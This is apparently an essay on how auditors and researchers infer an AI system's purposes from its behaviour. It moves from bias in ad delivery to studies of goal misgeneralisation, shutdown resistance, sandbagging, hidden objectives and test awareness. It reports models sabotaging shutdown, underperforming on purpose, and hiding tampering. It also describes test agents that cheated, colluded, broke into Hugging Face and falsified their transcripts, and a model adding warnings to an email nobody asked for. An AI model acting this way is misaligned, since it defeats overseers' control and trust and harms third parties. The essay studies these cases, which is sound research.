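Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious remedy, which was to buy a separate campaign for women, but the platform rejected it because American law restricts aiming job ads at one gender. The platform's rule applied to what the campaign did, so it blocked an attempt to correct an imbalance just as it would have blocked an attempt to create one.

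### What a platform's own tests compare

Cost can't fully explain who sees a job ad. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, report a test they ran on Facebook and Instagram in 2018 with the City of Detroit, which wanted to recruit staff. They aimed 12 job ads and two public service announcements at the same audience, people aged 18 to 40 living within 20 miles of City Hall.

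The ads reached 96,150 people in three weeks, about half of them women. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for a domestic violence officer, which pictured mostly women, and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer, which had a man in the foreground. They made up 57.0% of those who saw one of the announcements, which was about school attendance.

All the ads competed for the same people over the same period. If women simply cost more to reach, every ad should have lost women to a similar extent. The differences between the ads suggest that their content also affected who saw them. Platforms estimate how relevant an ad is to each user and use that estimate in the auction. But the test can't show why the platform treated the patrol officer ad as more relevant to men, because the platform's calculations are secret.

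Braun and Schwartz used Facebook's own tool for A/B tests, the standard way for a company to find out which of two ads works better. The tool randomises only which ad each user is eligible to see. The platform then chooses which eligible users actually see the ad, and it chooses differently for each ad. Braun and Schwartz call this divergent delivery.

It can make the worse ad look better. Suppose that 4% of women and 2% of men click on ad A when they see it, and that ad B does a tenth better with both, at 4.4% and 2.2%. If the platform shows A to an audience that is 80% women and B to one that is 30% women, the test reports

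- A: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 2% = 3.6%
- B: 0.3 × 4.4% + 0.7 × 2.2% = 2.86%

An advertiser who knew the share of women in each audience could correct for this. But platforms also sort people by interests and habits that they don't disclose, so two audiences with the same share of women may still differ.

It also doesn't help to hold back some of the chosen users as a comparison group for each ad, as the Detroit test did. This measures each ad's effect on the people the platform chose for it, but the platform chose different people for each ad.

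In an A/B test, the advertiser wants to know how people respond to each ad, and the platform's choice of audience distorts the comparison. AdFisher avoided this problem because it assigned browsers a gender at random and then measured which ads they saw, so the platform's choice of audience was part of what it measured.

An auditor who relies on a network's market research should therefore ask how the network obtained it. If the scores for ad1, ad2 and ad3 came from A/B tests on a platform, they may partly reflect who saw each ad. Audit could then flag a network that showed the best ad for marketing, or pass one that showed a worse ad. A fair comparison would require the platform to show each ad to the same mix of people. Braun and Schwartz think platforms are unlikely to offer this, because they and their advertisers would earn less while the test was running.

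## How does the problem arise in tests of AI models?

The people who run an advertising network decide what it is for. AI developers have less control over a model's purpose, because training rewards a model for what it does, and several purposes can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. Once training is over, the developers, much like an auditor with a log, can see what the model did but can't tell from that alone which purpose produced it.

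### The agent that ignored the coin

The classic example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn rewards. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward.

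The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. They compare it to the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied in inverse reinforcement learning.

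How often the agent gets the coin does not reliably show whether it is trying to get it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

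Developers can change the training, which an auditor usually can't do. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and showed that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Both remedies require the developers to think of the rival goal in advance.

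Instead of learning to move right, the agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, so it was not trying to get to the wall.

The agent's internal workings suggested a different answer. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. A researcher who examined only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Evidence from inside a system can therefore mislead if it comes from a part that doesn't control the behaviour being predicted.

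### Can we measure whether an agent has a goal?

An agent that misses the coin might be pursuing something else, or it might just be acting at random. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to measure how far behaviour looks like the pursuit of a given goal. They take the best prediction we could make by assuming that the agent pursues the goal with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. They then compare it with guessing at random. For a single choice among k actions, the score is

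max E[log q(a | s)] + log k,

where q(a | s) is the predicted probability of action a in situation s, and the maximum is over all levels of competence.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right and goes towards some cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 80%, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

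We can apply this measure to the two advertising networks. If they serve only a website with equal numbers of women and men, both always show ad2. Each network then gets log 3 (about 1.10), the maximum score with three ads, for both marketing and kickbacks. Suppose instead that they serve three websites equally often, with audiences that are 10%, 50% and 90% women. The compliant network now shows a different ad on each website, and the scores are as follows.

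| Network | Score for marketing without gender | Score for kickbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1.10 | 0 |
| Kickback | 0.09 | 1.10 |

The measure, like a longer log, separates the purposes only if they sometimes lead to different ads. It also gives the maximum score to an agent that always takes the worst action for a goal. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest adding a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance.

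They also prove that if an agent's choices can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for pursuing that step as for pursuing the outcome. In CoinRun's training levels, reaching the coin meant reaching the right-hand end. An agent that cared only about the coin would therefore have scored at least as high for pursuing the end of the level as for pursuing the coin.

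Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how we describe the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Looking inside the agent doesn't settle how to describe the goal either, since a researcher must first decide which internal states count as having the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the calculations needed to measure goal-directedness quickly become impractical when several agents respond to one another.

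CoinRun illustrates their point about description, since "move right" and "move to the wall" seemed to be the same goal until the researchers changed the wall. But an auditor who wants to choose between two purposes doesn't need a complete account of what the agent wants. For her, the more serious problem is that a purpose she hasn't considered may score just as high.

### Did models resist shutdown to save themselves?

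Language models are much harder to describe than the CoinRun agent, and researchers often disagree about why the models act as they do. *Model Incrimination* (2026) argues that worrying behaviour does not establish that a model has bad aims, because something harmless, such as confusion, may also cause it. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports the same criticism of earlier tests.

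Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. It might have been trying to preserve itself or to finish the maths.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar 2025 experiment with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of each version and counted the model as complying only if its next action was to ask for the next problem.

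| Version of the test | Complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, but the machine's shutdown also means that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

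The 7% figure overstates how common resistance was, because the strict definition also counts a model that saved its work first. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage. But in the second version, some of the model's actions were harder to excuse, such as trying to rename the shutdown file or remove the file's permission to run.

The last two rows are the most informative about purpose. Once the model has submitted its answers, a shutdown no longer interferes with the maths, but it would still matter to a model that wanted to survive. A threat to replace the model should likewise matter only to a model that wanted to survive. Gemini did not resist in either case. With clear instructions, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 trials, whether or not they faced replacement.

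If a model complies 1,000 times out of 1,000, we can be 95% confident that it would resist less than about 0.3% of the time in the same test. This doesn't show that it gives no weight to survival, because a model with a slight preference for survival might still comply every time, just as a network with only a slight interest in kickbacks might always do as it should. Google DeepMind accepts this possibility, and also that the models may not have believed anyone would really wipe them.

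Palisade found in a follow-up that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well. The DeepMind researchers took this as further evidence that behaviour in this test depends too heavily on wording to reveal much about a survival drive.

One commenter on their post worried that a model with almost any goal can see that a shutdown would get in the way, and that instructions can't anticipate every harmful step a model might take for such a reason. He objected that they had instead ruled out a motive he had never attributed to models, valuing survival for its own sake. One reply was that the experiment gave no evidence that models learn in training to preserve themselves in general, which differs from resisting because shutdown would interrupt the present task.

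Both sides can accept that the models resisted in order to finish the maths. The resistance would then be a means to an end, and the test can't show how often a model would reason the same way when its instructions didn't cover the situation. Calling the instructions ambiguous also seems too generous to the model in the second version, which required it to comply, because in 16% of trials it did something else first.

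*Why did my model do that?* (Aditya and Gerson, 2026) examined a similar case in which models appeared to underperform deliberately. The models answered easy arithmetic questions after reading in a document that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have its knowledge removed. DeepSeek R1 did badly on purpose 60.5% of the time. When the researchers made it clear that the user did not want a low score, the rate fell to 4.2%, although the penalty for a high score still applied. For o3, the rate fell from 31.6% to 0%.

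The researchers concluded that R1 had mostly misunderstood what the user wanted. They were less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning. One of R1's reasoning traces is open to either reading. It contains the question of whether the user wants a low score, but also a stated goal of being deployed and a calculation of how many answers to get wrong.

### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

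In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave six days of on-site access to investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 later joined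 the attack.

The obvious guess is that they wanted to steal the answers. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Several pieces of evidence support this:

- The agents already had the answers. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how the test generated its flags, and one agent had confirmed that the method worked.
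- They thought the answers weren't enough. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way.
- They had been trying to fool the scorer for more than a day before the attack, and these efforts accounted for most of the activity on their message board.
- They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, would reveal more about the scorer.

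An agent whose name began with PHASEONE had organised much of the earlier work on fooling the scorer. During the attack, it asked other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym targets. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted only to cheat on the test would also have lost interest then, but METR notes that the PHASEONE agent's transcript ended shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of its computing budget.

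The agents feared a scorer that would check how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had. An auditor who assumed the agents knew this would find that the attack did not improve their scores, and would have to look for another purpose. METR could explain the attack only because it had evidence of what the agents believed.

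The agents acted for different reasons. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some may have taken other agents' requests as instructions, and a researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to cooperate in some situations. The online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious.

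METR is fairly confident about what the agents did but describes its answers as preliminary. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that same model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had deceptively labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR asked a second copy to review the case, and that copy made excuses for the agent.

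The investigators also couldn't run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. They could study its records but not change its circumstances to see whether it would still attack. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, although METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

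These agents were trying to falsify their logs, which auditors usually assume are accurate. Some learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, although every case it saw was a small and obvious trial. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with their records. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

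### What written reasoning adds

Much of METR's evidence about motives came from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they act. A log of actions shows that an agent searched Hugging Face for records, but a chain of thought can also show what it expected to find there and which other plans it considered. The agents made little effort to disguise this reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. If a developer rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, a model could learn to write it regardless of what it then did.

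But a model's written reasoning is output, just as its actions are. A kickback network could write "ad2 scores best for marketing" before showing ad2, and the statement would be true. To learn whether a stated reason affects the model's actions, researchers have to change the circumstances it refers to, or change the reasoning itself, and see whether the model acts differently.

Aditya and Gerson did the first with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They asked it to improve an email seeking investment for a company based in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority. In 65% of trials, the model added a warning to the email, which the researchers counted as whistleblowing. They asked the model to justify its changes, and in separate trials they altered the files to remove one concern at a time.

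| Concern | Share of whistleblowing runs that cited it | Whistleblowing after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 54% |
| Complying with the law | 97% | 56% |
| Ethics | 84% | 35% |

The model cited ethics least often of the three motives, but removing the ethical concern had by far the largest effect. When the researchers made it rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which fits the experimental result better. Asking a model to rank its reasons may therefore be more useful than asking it to list them.

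The comparison is not quite fair because some alterations were larger than others. The researchers removed the ethical concern by replacing surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles, but they removed the legal one just by adding a statement that the company was acting lawfully. One cause can also hide the effect of another. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced whistleblowing only from 65% to 59%, but the same move reduced it from 19% to 3% after the researchers had removed several other concerns.

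Changing who received the email made a larger difference. The model gave a warning 88% of the time when writing to the company's board, 65% to new investors, 29% to a reporter and 11% to landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that it wanted to protect people who might lose money and was not acting on a uniform objection to the surveillance. But these two motives are compatible, since a person who objects to surveillance on ethical grounds may also think it wrong to mislead an investor.

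A model's account of its own conduct can depend on how the question is framed. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, had to find a secret number using unreliable hints, and it could cheat by opening the file that contained the number. It cheated 76.8% of the time. When the researchers asked afterwards whether its conduct was legitimate, it said yes in about 80% of cases, but it never said yes when they presented the same conduct as someone else's. The first answer looks like an excuse, and an auditor who had asked only that question might have attributed the cheating to an honest misunderstanding.

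Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affects its behaviour by making the model rewrite parts of that reasoning. During a maths test, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy wrote that it had tampered with the test, making it too easy, to stop developers from using the model in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering 46.9% of the time, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a human whistleblower.

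R1's reasoning often mentioned that it was the same model that had written the note and should be consistent with it. When Aditya and Gerson repeatedly made R1 replace sentences about this earlier copy as it wrote them, the rate of concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. The sentences therefore contributed to the concealment, but most of it remained without them. The rest might come from other parts of the reasoning, or from something R1 did not write down.

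### Finding an objective that a model conceals

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested auditors on a model whose purpose the experimenters already knew. The experimenters had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models and to avoid admitting this. Reward models are programs that developers use to score answers during training. They imitate human judgements of quality, but they sometimes give high scores to answers that people wouldn't prefer.

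Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The result fits the theory, since the successful teams had evidence about where the behaviour came from as well as the behaviour itself. But only one team worked without that evidence, and it may have failed for other reasons. The successful teams also had access to both the parameters and the training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more.

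### When a model recognises the test

Good behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret even when nobody has planted an objective in the model. A model that always behaves well will pass, but so will one that behaves well only when it detects a test. If the second model detects every test, further passes will not distinguish it from the first.

More tests help if the model sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise a test. If such a model recognised each test with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would pass 20 tests with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so 20 passes would lower her estimate from 10% to about 1.3%. But if all the tests shared the same telltale feature, the model might recognise either all of them or none, and the later passes would add very little evidence.

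Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Gemini sometimes wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, and that the real challenge might be to finish the maths despite it. It did so in 33% of the trials in which it failed to comply. Fewer failures followed an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, but Gemini raised this possibility in 89% of them. A model that treats a shutdown as part of a puzzle may resist it without being inclined to resist a real shutdown.

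Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that notices that its setting is artificial from one that works out what the test is measuring and adjusts its behaviour. Only the second has a clear way to manipulate the result. In the email test, Kimi K2.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of trials, and it behaved almost the same way in those trials as in the others. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the artificial setting but wasn't gaming the test.

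This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers only suspicions that the model wrote down. If the model recognised the test equally often in both groups but mentioned this in only one, its behaviour would also have been the same in both. To rule that out, the researchers would need to vary how realistic the test was and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

More realistic tests also reduce the risk of measuring something other than the model's motives. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) warns that conflicting instructions and unintended hints can produce striking behaviour that reflects only flaws in the test. An auditor who removes these flaws still can't infer a motive from a single action, but she has fewer innocent explanations to rule out.
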